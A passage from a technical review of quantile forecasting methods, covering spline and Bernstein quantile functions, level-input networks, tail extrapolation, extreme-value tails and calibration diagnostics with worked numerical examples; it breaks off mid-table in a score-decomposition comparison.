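The three curves almost agree at 0.95 and differ by a factor of three at 0.999. This kind of model gives an estimate for any quantile level, but far beyond the last knot the estimate depends mostly on the tail formula. A network can learn η from outcomes above the last knot if it trains on enough series to include many of them.

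CRPS still has an exact formula with either tail, so training needs no approximation. The learned tail and the extra knots increase the number of parameters from K in the basic version to K + 2S, where K is the number of fixed levels and S is the number of extra knots.

### Bernstein polynomials

A spline has corners at its knots, and its density jumps there. A Bernstein polynomial gives a smooth curve with the same kind of guarantee. With degree n and coefficients θ₀ to θₙ it is

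Q(τ) = Σ θₖ · C(n, k) · τᵏ · (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The factors that multiply the coefficients are the binomial probabilities of k successes in n trials, so they are positive and add up to 1. Q(τ) is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients, and the weight moves from θ₀ to θₙ as τ rises. The slope of the curve is

n · Σ (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) · C(n−1, k) · τᵏ · (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ

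If the coefficients are in ascending order, every term is non-negative and the curve never falls. A network can ensure this order by outputting θ₀ and the non-negative steps between successive coefficients.

With degree 3 and coefficients 41, 46, 47 and 76, the weights at level 0.5 are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the median is 49.5. The 0.1 quantile is 42.4 and the 0.9 quantile is 68.1. These four coefficients give quantiles close to the shop's 42, 50 and 68. Ascending coefficients guarantee a rising curve, but the curve can also rise without them, as it does with 41, 47, 46 and 76.

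Every coefficient affects the whole curve, so improving the fit in the upper tail can shift the median slightly, whereas changing a spline's last slope affects only the part above the last knot. The curve runs from θ₀ to θₙ, so, like the plain spline, it has a largest possible value. Computing the exact CRPS requires finding the level at which the curve equals the outcome, which generally takes a numerical search. Averaging the pinball loss over a grid of levels avoids that search.

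### Training a spline for stable forecasts

A shop that forecasts Saturday's demand on Wednesday will forecast it again on Thursday. The update is usually more accurate, but it may also force the shop to change orders it has already placed. Van Belle and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated newsvendor who can order three, two and one days ahead. One forecaster always errs in the same direction and gradually approaches the truth, while the other alternates between too high and too low. Their CRPS is practically identical at every horizon. A newsvendor who ordered the most profitable quantile each time earned 0.8% more profit with the steady forecasts when the product's margin was high and 2.1% more when it was low. If the newsvendor waited until the last day to order, profits were the same.

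The remedy is a training loss with two parts:

(1 − λ) · CRPS + λ · distance between successive forecasts for the same day

Both parts are scaled by the typical step-to-step change of the series, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The distance is the average gap between the two quantile curves over all levels, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance:

W = ∫ |Q_new(τ) − Q_old(τ)| dτ

If Thursday's curve for Saturday is 1 unit higher than Wednesday's at every level, W is 1. W is also 1 if Thursday's curve differs only in the last piece of the three-piece spline, ending at 105 instead of 85. The gap then grows from 0 at level 0.9 to 20 at level 1, so W is ½ × 0.1 × 20 = 1. Computing W during training requires both full curves, which a curve-output network provides without simulation.

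They tested the loss on two data sets from forecasting competitions: 48,000 monthly series, mostly from business and economics, and daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products. The table shows how much they reduced instability (the average W) by accepting a given drop in accuracy.

| Increase in CRPS | Less instability, monthly series | Less instability, product sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
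| 2.5% | 45% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The first 1% increase in CRPS brings the largest reduction in instability. Keeping the first forecast for each day and never updating it removes all instability, but this raised CRPS by 29% on the monthly series and by only 4% on product sales. In the sales data, a newer forecast is therefore hardly better than an older one, so smoothing the updates loses little accuracy.

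The average CRPS understates the loss of accuracy for anyone who uses high quantiles. On the monthly series, the 1% loss in average CRPS came with a 2.4% loss on a version of CRPS that emphasises the tails. Tail quantiles move more between updates, so the penalty affects them most. A shop that wants steady high quantiles above all can weight W towards the tails. At the same 1% loss in average CRPS, this reduced tail instability on the monthly series by 51% instead of 40%, but the loss of accuracy in the tails rose from 2.4% to 3.9%.

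Averaging each new forecast with the previous smoothed one is simpler, requires no change to training, and does nearly as well. It was slightly worse on the monthly series with moderate smoothing, about the same on product sales, and better with strong smoothing.

### The level as an input

A level-input network is a function f(x, τ) of the history x and the level τ. In training, each observation gets a random level between 0 and 1, which is used in both the network and the pinball loss. The expected loss is the pinball loss averaged over all levels, which equals half the CRPS.

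The three-piece spline shows how rough the estimate is. Suppose demand is 60 and the random levels are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95. The forecasts are 44, 54.5 and 76.5, and the losses are 3.2, 3.3 and 0.8. Twice their average is 4.88, close to the exact CRPS of 4.97. With a single level, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0 to 10. This noise averages out over many training steps. Because the same parameters are used for all levels, training at level 0.61 also improves the forecast at 0.6.

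The level is only one number, and a network may need to react sharply to small changes in it near 0 and 1. Implicit quantile networks, which researchers first developed for reinforcement learning, therefore expand the level into many numbers. Gouttes and colleagues use 64 cosines:

cos(0), cos(πτ), cos(2πτ), …, cos(63πτ)

When τ falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the second of the 64 cosines barely changes, from −0.95 to −0.94, but the last jumps from −0.59 to 0.98. A small layer turns the cosines into a vector φ, and the network multiplies each entry of its summary of the history by one plus the matching entry of φ. Two more layers turn the result into a forecast.

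If τ is a random number between 0 and 1, f(x, τ) is a random draw from the predictive distribution, so the same network can simulate outcomes. Gouttes and colleagues simulate 100 paths recursively, drawing a new random level for each time step. Park and colleagues also generate paths, but they use one level for the whole path. For example, a path with level 0.9 follows each day's 0.9 quantile throughout the week, which assumes that the days are perfectly dependent.

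Gouttes and colleagues compared their implicit quantile network with the 2019 spline design, using 50 pieces for the spline and the same recurrent network in both. The implicit quantile network had the lower CRPS on electricity use (0.060 against 0.078), road traffic (0.139 against 0.153) and visits to Wikipedia pages (0.207 against 0.283). They trained all the networks for only ten passes with untuned settings, and the spline had to learn its knots, so the gap may partly reflect the spline's slower training. On artificial data with three separate peaks, the two scored almost the same (0.776 and 0.780).

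### Any-quantile models for electricity demand

In *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2024), Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues added the quantile level as an input to two existing forecasting networks, ESRNN and N-BEATS. ESRNN combines exponential smoothing, which tracks the level and weekly pattern of a series, with a recurrent network. N-BEATS is a stack of blocks, each of which forecasts from the part of the history that earlier blocks left unexplained. The data are hourly electricity demand for 35 European countries, with averages ranging from 383 megawatt-hours in Montenegro to 58,941 in Germany. The networks use one week of history to forecast the next 48 hours and are tested on 2018.

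| Model | CRPS (MWh) | CRPS relative to mean demand | Error of the median (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-quantile ESRNN | 195.9 | 1.72 | 2.32 |
| Any-quantile N-BEATS | 211.2 | 1.84 | 2.47 |
| WaveNet (neural network) | 293.4 | 2.52 | 3.39 |
| Exponential smoothing | 325.8 | 2.64 | 3.48 |
| Same hour last week | 502.6 | 3.95 | 5.08 |

The any-quantile ESRNN's CRPS was 33% lower than that of WaveNet, the best of the nine competitors. Much of the gain probably came from a network better suited to this kind of data, because the ESRNN's median forecast was also 32% more accurate, and the neural competitors came from a software library and weren't specially adapted. The ESRNN's quantiles were well calibrated. The share of outcomes below a forecast differed from the stated level by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.6 for WaveNet. However, its 98% and 99.8% intervals were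 often too narrow.

The simplest version of N-BEATS adds the level to the end of the week of demand figures. Because the level is between 0 and 1 and the demand figures are in the tens of thousands, the level has little effect. CRPS was 287 with this input and 215 after Smyl and colleagues scaled the history to a size similar to the level's. The error of the median was about 2.6% in both cases, so the network without scaling had learned the middle of the distribution but not how the forecast should change with the level.

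Adding the quantile level to every block gave the best accuracy, with a CRPS of 211, but forecasting 100 quantiles then takes 100 runs through nearly the whole network. Adding it only in the last block gave a CRPS of 212.5, and only that block has to run again for each level. This suggests that summarising the history mostly doesn't depend on the quantile level.

The levels don't have to be drawn uniformly. For ESRNN, Smyl and colleagues use a distribution that puts about 46% of the draws below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for uniform draws. The loss then estimates a version of CRPS that gives more weight to the tails. The best forecast at each level is still the true quantile, but the network trains more often on levels that are hard to fit.

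### Which level-input networks keep the order

Nothing in an ordinary level-input network stops the forecast from falling as the level rises, so its quantiles can cross.

Gouttes and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting their 100 simulated values and reading the quantiles off the sorted list. The 0.99 quantile then depends on the one or two highest values. Smyl and colleagues sort the outputs for each hour. This is essential for ESRNN, whose CRPS rises from 195.9 to 264.2 without sorting. Sorting needs more than one quantile, however, so a user who asks for the 0.75 quantile alone gets an unsorted forecast, and that forecast can change if the user asks for other levels at the same time.

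To guarantee that quantiles don't cross, the network's output must never fall as the quantile level rises. Brando, Gimeno and Vitrià trained a network with positive outputs as the slope of the quantile function and then integrated it. Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025) instead adapted deep lattice networks to forecasting in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*.

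A lattice is a table of values with interpolation between them. Suppose it has two inputs, the level and a measure of heat between 0 and 1, and these four values:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Heat 1 | 44 | 90 |

At heat 0.5, the forecast is halfway between the rows, so it rises from 43 at level 0 to 74 at level 1, and its value at level 0.5 is 58.5. Between levels 0 and 1, the forecast increases by 16 when heat is 0 and by 46 when heat is 1, and for any heat in between the increase is a weighted average of the two. So if each row is in ascending order, the forecast never decreases as the level rises, for any input, including those that never appeared in training. Training restores this order whenever an update breaks it.

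Lattices grow quickly as inputs are added. A lattice with k points along each of D inputs stores kᴰ values, which comes to 14,641 for 11 points and four inputs. Erdmann and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network to compress 246 input variables into a short summary. They pass parts of the summary to many small lattices, each of which also receives the quantile level, and combine the results in a final layer that preserves the order of the quantiles.

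They forecast sunlight at a weather station in Norway, hour by hour for 36 hours, and compared the lattice network with an ordinary neural network on the same recurrent base. The ordinary network produced crossings in about 3% of cases. Its median was about as accurate as the lattice network's, with an average error of 42.6 against 43.3. Its intervals missed the stated coverage by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 for the lattice network.

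The CRPS results are harder to interpret. The ordinary network scored 27.7 and the lattice 29.2, but a simple linear output layer had the best score, 24.4, even though its intervals were far too narrow. Erdmann and colleagues blame their approximation of CRPS, which adds up pinball losses at 11 levels. Since such a sum is a proper score, it shouldn't favour intervals that are too narrow, so the CRPS figures are weak evidence for either network. The lattice is also slow, taking more than two seconds per pass on a laptop, and each additional level needs another pass through the lattices.

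### Aurora-X

The largest level-input network so far is Aurora-X (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained forecasting model with about a billion parameters, designed to return any quantile without simulation. As in Timestral, a Transformer fills in a vector for each future patch, here a block of 48 time steps. The level enters only in the output layers, so one pass through the Transformer serves all levels. This design is in line with the finding on electricity demand that adding the level late is accurate enough and takes much less computation.

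The output layers expand the requested quantile level into 128 cosines, pass these through a small network and add the result to a projection of the patch's vector. This sum determines how the values in each of four further layers are shifted and scaled. The output is 48 values, one per time step, all at the requested level. During training, each patch gets 100 random levels between 0 and 1, which gives a much less noisy estimate of CRPS than a single level would.

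Aurora-X has no built-in protection against quantile crossing. Crossings may be rare with a billion parameters and 100 levels per patch, but Wu and colleagues don't guarantee ordered quantiles, so a user who needs them should sort the outputs.

On GIFT-Eval, Aurora-X scored 0.4665 on the weighted quantile loss, which the benchmark uses to calculate CRPS. This would put it between TimesFM-3 (0.456) and Chronos-2 (0.485). GIFT-Eval ignores levels outside 0.1 to 0.9, so the score doesn't show whether Aurora-X is accurate at 0.97 or 0.995. The score is also somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues chose some settings for each data set using feedback from the benchmark. On fev-bench, Aurora-X had the lowest quantile loss of the twelve models they compared.

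## Fixed levels or a learned quantile function

A fixed-level model and a learned quantile function can share the same network and the same pinball loss. The difference matters when a user needs a level that wasn't used in training. With a fixed-level model, the user must then retrain it or estimate the missing value from the levels it has. Retraining took Park and colleagues 10 to 60 minutes per run, with a network that learns one data set at a time. A large pretrained model takes far longer to retrain, so its users normally estimate the missing values.

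### Levels between the trained ones

The usual estimate for a level between two fixed levels lies on a straight line between the neighbouring quantiles, and it is often good enough. For a standard normal forecast (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles are 0.842 and 1.282. The line therefore gives 1.062 at level 0.85, where the true quantile is 1.036, and the expected pinball loss at that level is 0.03% above the minimum. With the three levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the line gives 0.641 at level 0.7 instead of 0.524. About 74% of outcomes then fall below the forecast instead of 70%, but the expected loss is only 0.7% above the minimum.

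A straight line does worse where the true quantile function bends sharply or jumps, as it does when outcomes cluster around separate peaks. On artificial data with three peaks, Park and colleagues recovered the distribution more accurately from 20 levels than from 5.

### Levels beyond the outermost one

The nine quantiles of the standard normal run from −1.28 to 1.28, so 10% of outcomes fall below them and 10% above. The true 0.99 quantile is 2.33, but the software's estimate depends on how it extends the curve past level 0.9. A flat tail repeats the outermost value. A linear tail extends the straight line between levels 0.8 and 0.9. The exponential tail from the previous section passes through the same two points and rises without limit as the level approaches 1.

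| Tail above level 0.9 | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | Outcomes at or below the 0.99 forecast | Expected loss at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quantiles | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 99% | 0.027 |
| Flat | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 90% | 0.060 |
| Linear | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 95.3% | 0.036 |
| Exponential | 1.72 | 2.74 | 4.20 | 99.7% | 0.028 |

The exponential tail is too high because a Gaussian tail thins out faster than an exponential one. Each time the probability above the quantile shrinks tenfold, the exponential tail adds 1.46, while the true quantile rises by 1.04 from level 0.9 to 0.99 and by 0.76 from 0.99 to 0.999. Overshooting adds little to the loss, because the quantile loss at level 0.99 is only 0.01 per unit when the forecast is too high.

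For a fat-tailed distribution the error goes the other way. For outcomes that follow a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the same rule gives 3.83 at level 0.99, where the true quantile is 4.54, and 6.02 at level 0.999, where it is 10.21. Quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9 give only limited information about which case applies.

Meyer and colleagues measured how much flat tails hurt forecasts on real data. Their pretrained model t0 outputs quantiles at five levels between 0.1 and 0.9, and for any level further out its software returns the nearest of these quantiles. Over the GIFT-Eval benchmark, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the requested 0.01 quantile, and 89.3% fell below the requested 0.99 quantile. Exponential tails like those Park and colleagues use lowered the scaled loss from 0.110 to 0.064 at level 0.01 and from 0.164 to 0.088 at level 0.99. These drops are similar to the drop of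 about half expected from the standard normal example.

Averaging the pinball loss over the nine levels gives the four versions in the table identical scores, because they agree at every level from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the exact CRPS rises by only 0.9%, from 0.564 to 0.569, when both tails are flat, although the loss at level 0.99 more than doubles. Anyone who needs extreme quantiles therefore has to score those levels separately.

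### Tests at untrained levels

Park and colleagues tested forecasts at untrained quantile levels on nine data sets: electricity use, road traffic, visits to Wikipedia pages and six collections from the M4 forecasting competition. They attached several output layers to the same convolutional network. The incremental layer learned either three levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) or five (adding 0.01 and 0.99), and they compared it with a Gaussian and the 2019 spline with learned knots. Each layer forecast level 0.7, which lies between the incremental layer's trained levels, and level 0.995, which lies above them. The scores are averages over four training runs.

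At level 0.7, the incremental layer with five levels beat the learned-knot spline and the Gaussian on seven of the nine data sets each. On electricity use its loss was 0.101, against 0.556 for the spline and 0.224 for the Gaussian. The layer did as well here with three levels as with five, because level 0.7 has the same neighbours, 0.5 and 0.9, in both cases.

The results at level 0.995 were more mixed. The table gives the loss on six of the nine data sets.

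| Data set | Incremental, 3 levels | Incremental, 5 levels | Learned-knot spline | Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity use | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.457 | 0.068 |
| Wikipedia visits | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.380 |
| M4 weekly | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| M4 monthly | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.115 |
| M4 yearly | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Road traffic | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0.152 | 0.075 |

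Adding the 0.01 and 0.99 levels reduced the loss at 0.995 on seven of the nine data sets, since the tail formula then extrapolates over a much shorter distance. The Gaussian still had a lower loss than the five-level layer on five of the nine.

The traffic figures reflect failed training. Averaged over the five trained levels, the incremental layer's loss was 1.31 and an ordinary fixed-level layer's was 1.48, both worse than the 1.0 that a forecast of zero for every hour would have scored. The fixed-level layer also put 42% of neighbouring quantile pairs in the wrong order on this data set, compared with at most 4% on each of the other eight.

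Some differences between layers come from the network they are attached to. When Park and colleagues attached each of four layers to the recurrent network DeepAR, the average loss on electricity use ranged only from 0.048 to 0.055. The incremental layer had the highest loss at level 0.995, and all four trained successfully on traffic.

They also report large gains on Wikipedia visits for their more flexible incremental spline, with an average loss of 0.051 and a standard deviation of 0.089 over four runs. Three runs with a loss of zero and one with 0.205 would produce these figures. Since a loss of zero requires perfect forecasts, three of the runs probably failed, and the gain is probably not real.

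The fixed-level layer has no forecast at 0.7 or 0.995, so the experiments don't measure how much accuracy a user loses by interpolating instead of retraining. They do show that learning the full curve sacrifices little accuracy at the trained levels. With five levels, the fixed-level layer had the lower average loss on five data sets and the incremental layer on four. Outside the traffic data set, the largest gap was on electricity use, where the incremental layer's loss was 17% higher.

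### Extreme-value tails

The tail formulas so far extend the curve from two quantiles, whereas methods based on extreme value theory use the most extreme past outcomes. The forecaster picks a threshold, such as the forecast 0.95 quantile, collects the amounts by which past outcomes exceeded it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. In theory, this family approximates the excesses well if the threshold is high enough. The forecast 0.99 quantile is the threshold plus the 0.8 quantile of the fitted distribution, because 0.99 is four fifths of the way from 0.95 to 1. With 1,000 past days, about 50 excesses contribute to this estimate, while only about ten days lie above the 0.99 quantile.

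The shape parameter of the fitted distribution determines the type of tail. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025), which attaches such tails to 19 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95, explains that a positive shape gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative shape gives a tail with an upper limit. A tail with an upper limit suits a quantity like wind farm output, which cannot rise much above capacity, whereas an exponential tail would put some probability on impossible values.

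*Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) compares the two approaches in 14 electricity regions. (Net load is demand minus local generation, such as solar power.) Quantile regression alone was not calibrated below level 0.01 or above 0.99 in any region. In cross-validation, it was reliable between 0.025 and 0.975 in ten regions and between 0.05 and 0.95 in the other four. Attaching Pareto tails at those levels gave forecasts consistent with calibration. These forecasts had wider intervals, so comparing width alone would have favoured quantile regression without the tails.

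If the threshold is too low, the Pareto approximation is poor, and if it is too high, few excesses remain to fit. Excesses are also too rare to let every parameter depend on the weather, so *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) keeps the shape parameter constant and lets a few weather variables affect the rest of the tail. Since faults are counts, it uses a version of the Pareto distribution for whole numbers. For ordinary days, it uses quantile regression on a coarse grid of levels.

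Neural networks can also split the task this way. Besher and colleagues describe a flood-risk model by Pasche and Engelke (2024) in which one recurrent network estimates an intermediate quantile and another outputs the Pareto parameters for that day's conditions.

### A very dense grid

A model can also make its grid so fine that few requests fall between or outside its levels. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) presents a pretrained model that outputs 999 quantiles, from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001. The model predicts one column of an ordinary table from the others and isn't designed for time series. In the standard normal example, only two outcomes in a thousand would lie outside this grid, and the 0.99 quantile would need no extrapolation.

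The software sorts the 999 values, connects them with straight lines and adds exponential tails. It fits each tail to the outermost 20 quantiles by least squares, so an error in one quantile changes the tail less than it would if the tail had to pass through two points. For the standard normal, this method estimates the 0.9999 quantile as 3.90, while the exponential tail from the nine-level grid estimates it as 5.67. The true value is 3.72.

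Like a curve-output network, the model has closed formulas for the density, the mean, the variance and the CRPS. Its point forecast is the average of the 999 quantiles. In preliminary tests, this average gave more accurate point forecasts than training on squared error or dividing the range into bins.

Using a dense grid of quantile levels does not add training data. At level 0.999, only one outcome in a thousand should exceed the forecast, so a network trained on a few short series would learn little about that quantile. TabICLv2 trains on about 35 million artificial data sets, and the accuracy of its extreme quantiles depends on how realistic the noise in those data sets is.

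The drawback is a large output layer. A forecasting model that predicts 32 time steps at once, as Timestral does, would need 31,968 outputs per patch instead of 672.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the distributions only on toy data. On four artificial problems with known answers, the forecasts closely matched the true curves. The problem with the heaviest tails mixes two Gaussians, one four times as wide as the other. The mixture's tails eventually thin faster than an exponential, so the test can't show whether the exponential tail is too short for outcomes like flood levels or insurance losses.

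### Random levels in training

A fixed-level model trains on every level in its list at every step, while a level-input network trains on randomly drawn levels. Aurora-X draws 100 uniform levels for each patch, so on average one of them is above 0.99, but 37% of patches get no level that high. Chronos-2 has 0.99 on its list, so it trains on that level at every step. Extreme levels also contribute little to the total loss. For a perfect standard normal forecast, the expected loss is 0.399 at the median and 0.027 at level 0.99, so errors in the middle dominate training. This is one reason to draw extreme levels more often, as Smyl and colleagues do for one of their electricity networks.

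Wu and colleagues chose random quantile levels for Aurora-X because a fixed list makes custom intervals and tail quantiles harder to get directly. However, users have to sort the predicted quantiles themselves. A network that outputs a whole quantile curve keeps them in order, but the form of the curve limits which tail shapes it can represent.

Simulation is the slowest way to get extreme quantiles. With Toto's 256 samples, the 0.99 quantile depends on the two or three highest values. Meyer and colleagues report that the sampling took about two hours on a subset of 12 test cases. In contrast, t0 only has to apply a formula to five numbers to get its exponential tails.

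Simulating paths requires draws from the whole distribution, and a grid with flat tails distorts those draws. In the standard normal example, replacing every draw outside ±1.28 with the nearest endpoint reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.82. In the earlier example of demand that starts at 50 and changes randomly each day, simulating paths this way would give a 0.9 quantile of about 78 seven days ahead, instead of 83.9.

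### Output types compared on the same network

The cleanest evidence on output types is still the experiment by Adler and colleagues. Quantile, Student's t and mixture layers were about equally well calibrated, and the Gaussian layer was worse. The quantile layers they retrained for the experiment forecast as well as the models' original ones. In a further test, mixtures of five Gaussians or five Student's t distributions were as well calibrated as quantiles, so the Gaussian layer did worse because the shape of a single Gaussian is too rigid.

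The gap between stated and observed shares depended more on the data than on the choice among flexible outputs. With the original quantile layers, it averaged 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points on hourly counts of product reviews and 15 to 26 points on monthly patent counts. Adler and colleagues suggest that future work check quantile levels such as 0.001 and 0.999.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* extends the check to levels 0.01 and 0.99 for four models, each with a different output type. For Chronos-2 (quantiles) and Moirai-Base (a parametric distribution), errors shrank towards the tails, but the error at level 0.99 was still about one percentage point, as large as the probability above that level. For Chronos-T5 (bins) and Sundial (samples), more than 11% of outcomes fell below the 0.01 quantile, rather than the expected 1%. Because the models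 also differ in size and training data, the effect of output type can't be isolated.

### Quantile regression against engression

Engression learns a whole distribution without quantile levels. It adds random noise to the history before the network processes it, so each draw gives a different forecast path. Training minimises the energy score, which extends the sample form of CRPS to whole paths.

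*EngressionTS* compares engression with quantile regression on 11 networks and three data sets (solar power, electricity use and road traffic). The quantile regression models were trained at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Engression had the lower CRPS in 23 of the 33 comparisons, but the gaps varied widely. On electricity use, engression scored 0.028 and quantile regression 0.043 with one network, while with another they scored 0.098 and 0.041.

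The 95% intervals of both methods were too narrow, but coverage was closer to 95% with quantile regression in 23 of the 33 comparisons. Its median coverage was about 80%, compared with 73% for engression. An interval from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile has 80% nominal coverage, so the software may have returned those quantiles when asked for the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. If so, better tails would improve the quantile models without retraining. This explanation doesn't apply to engression, because its 100 samples per forecast can represent a 95% interval.

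The comparison is weak evidence for either method. Each network used default settings, and each data set had only seven test windows. The ten repetitions changed the random draws at forecast time but not the training run, so a lucky or unlucky training run could account for some of the gaps.

### Checking the forecasts

A fixed-level model forecasts a few quantiles, and a user can test each one by counting how often outcomes fall at or below it. A learned quantile function gives a forecast at every level, so the user should test the levels that matter for the decision. If the function is a network that takes the level as an input, the user should also check that its forecasts never decrease as the level rises.

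The number of outcomes limits how well either design can be checked. With 1,000 independent outcomes, a correct 0.9 quantile should have between 88% and 92% of them at or below it in about 95 cases out of 100. For a correct 0.99 quantile, the range is about 98.4% to 99.6%, so the share above the forecast can differ fourfold by chance. At level 0.999, only one outcome is expected above the forecast, so the check provides almost no evidence of whether the quantile is correct. A learned function can return a 0.999 quantile, but the user can verify it no better than one from a fixed grid.

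### Which design suits which use

A shop with stable costs needs only one quantile level, and the simplest choice is to train the model directly on that level. If the costs change from day to day but the level stays between 0.1 and 0.9, as for many wind producers, linear interpolation between nine or more levels is accurate enough for smooth distributions. The experiments give little reason to expect a measurable gain from a learned quantile function in this case.

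The evidence favours training on levels such as 0.95 or 0.99 directly if there are enough data to learn them. If a model's highest trained level is 0.9, an exponential tail above it is much better than a flat one. For levels that few past outcomes reach, the net-load results favour a Pareto tail fitted to the data.

A learned function has the clearest advantage when users need many different levels, smooth densities or simulated paths from one model. A dense grid with fitted tails can serve the same users, but it needs a much larger output layer.

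The evidence does not show whether training on random levels or on a fixed list of about 20 gives better extreme quantiles. None of these experiments trains the same network both ways and scores the extreme quantiles. Comparing Aurora-X with Chronos-2 comes closest, but the two models differ in size, architecture and training data.

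## Checking and correcting calibration

Quantile forecasts are often miscalibrated, whichever design produced them. A forecaster can detect this by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, and can often correct it without retraining the model.

### Coverage counts

The share of outcomes at or below a quantile forecast, its coverage, should be close to the quantile level. Counting at several levels shows what kind of error a forecaster makes, as in these three invented cases:

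| Forecasts | Coverage at level 0.1 | At level 0.5 | At level 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too narrow | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Too wide | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| Too high | 20% | 65% | 96% |

A calibration plot shows coverage against the level. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, forecasts that are too high lie above it, and forecasts that are too narrow start above it and end below it. Counting only the outcomes inside an interval can hide an error. In the last row, 96 − 20 = 76% of outcomes fall inside the 80% interval, which looks nearly right, although both ends are too high.

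The earlier chance ranges for 1,000 outcomes assume that the outcomes are independent. Seven forecasts issued on the same day tend to miss together, so 1,000 outcomes from 143 issue days contain less information than 1,000 outcomes from separate days. Coverage can therefore differ more from the level by chance.

### Right on average, wrong when the forecast is high

Suppose half of a shop's days are quiet and half are busy. The forecaster knows which kind is coming and issues a 0.9 quantile of 60 for quiet days and 80 for busy ones.

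| Day | Forecast | Ten equally likely demands | Coverage | True 0.9 quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 60 | 41, 43, 45, 47, 49, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 | 100% | 56 |
| Busy | 80 | 55, 60, 64, 67, 70, 72, 75, 78, 84, 92 | 80% | 84 |

Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but a shop that stocks the forecast quantity never runs out on quiet days and runs out on one busy day in five, twice as often as intended.

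*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Unconditional calibration requires the right coverage over all forecasts. Conditional calibration requires that, for every x, the τ quantile of outcomes after a forecast of x is also x. The shop's forecasts meet the first requirement but not the second, because the 0.9 quantile of demand after a forecast of 80 is 84.

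A quantile reliability diagram shows conditional calibration. It plots the forecast on one axis and the quantile of the outcomes that followed it on the other, here the points (60, 56) and (80, 84). Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Real forecasts rarely repeat a value exactly, so the forecaster has to group similar ones. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises:

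1. Sort the days by their forecast and put each outcome in a group of its own.
2. If a group has a higher value than the next group, merge the two and take the τ quantile of their combined outcomes as the new value.
3. Repeat until the values are in ascending order.

Suppose the outcomes on six days, sorted by median forecast, are 45, 42, 48, 57, 53 and 60. The first two are out of order, so they merge, and their median (the smaller value, by the usual convention) is 42. The fourth and fifth are also out of order and merge to 53. The recalibrated medians are 42, 42, 48, 53, 53 and 60. Four of them equal the day's outcome, so with only six days the curve mostly follows noise. Gneiting and Resin therefore use resampling to add a band to the diagram, showing how far a calibrated forecast would deviate from the diagonal by chance.

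### Splitting a score into three parts

A pinball loss combines errors that a forecaster can correct afterwards with a lack of information that no correction can fix. To separate them, compute the average loss of three forecasts:

- the forecast as issued: 1.74 in the shop's example
- the recalibrated forecast, 56 on quiet days and 84 on busy ones: 1.44
- the best constant forecast, which is the 0.9 quantile of all demands together, 78: 2.74

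Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration removes, 1.74 − 1.44 = 0.30. Discrimination is the gain from telling days apart, 2.74 − 1.44 = 1.30. Uncertainty is the loss of the constant forecast, 2.74, which depends only on the outcomes. The three parts make up the score:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.30 − 1.30 + 2.74 = 1.74

Gneiting and Resin also split miscalibration into two parts. The unconditional part is how much the forecaster could reduce the loss by adding the same number to every forecast, and the conditional part is the rest. The shop's overall coverage is already right, so adding a constant doesn't help, and the whole 0.30 is conditional.

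A constant forecast of 78 would pass both calibration checks, because its overall coverage is 90% and there is only one forecast value to condition on. But its loss is 2.74, much worse than the miscalibrated forecast's, because it is the same on quiet and busy days. Calibration alone is therefore not enough to choose between models.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found the same conflict in financial data. They evaluated forecasts of the 0.01 quantile of the next day's return on a US stock index futures contract from 2008 to 2022. Banks call this quantile the value at risk. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, GARCH is a standard volatility model, and historical simulation takes the quantile of the past 250 trading days' returns.

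| Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

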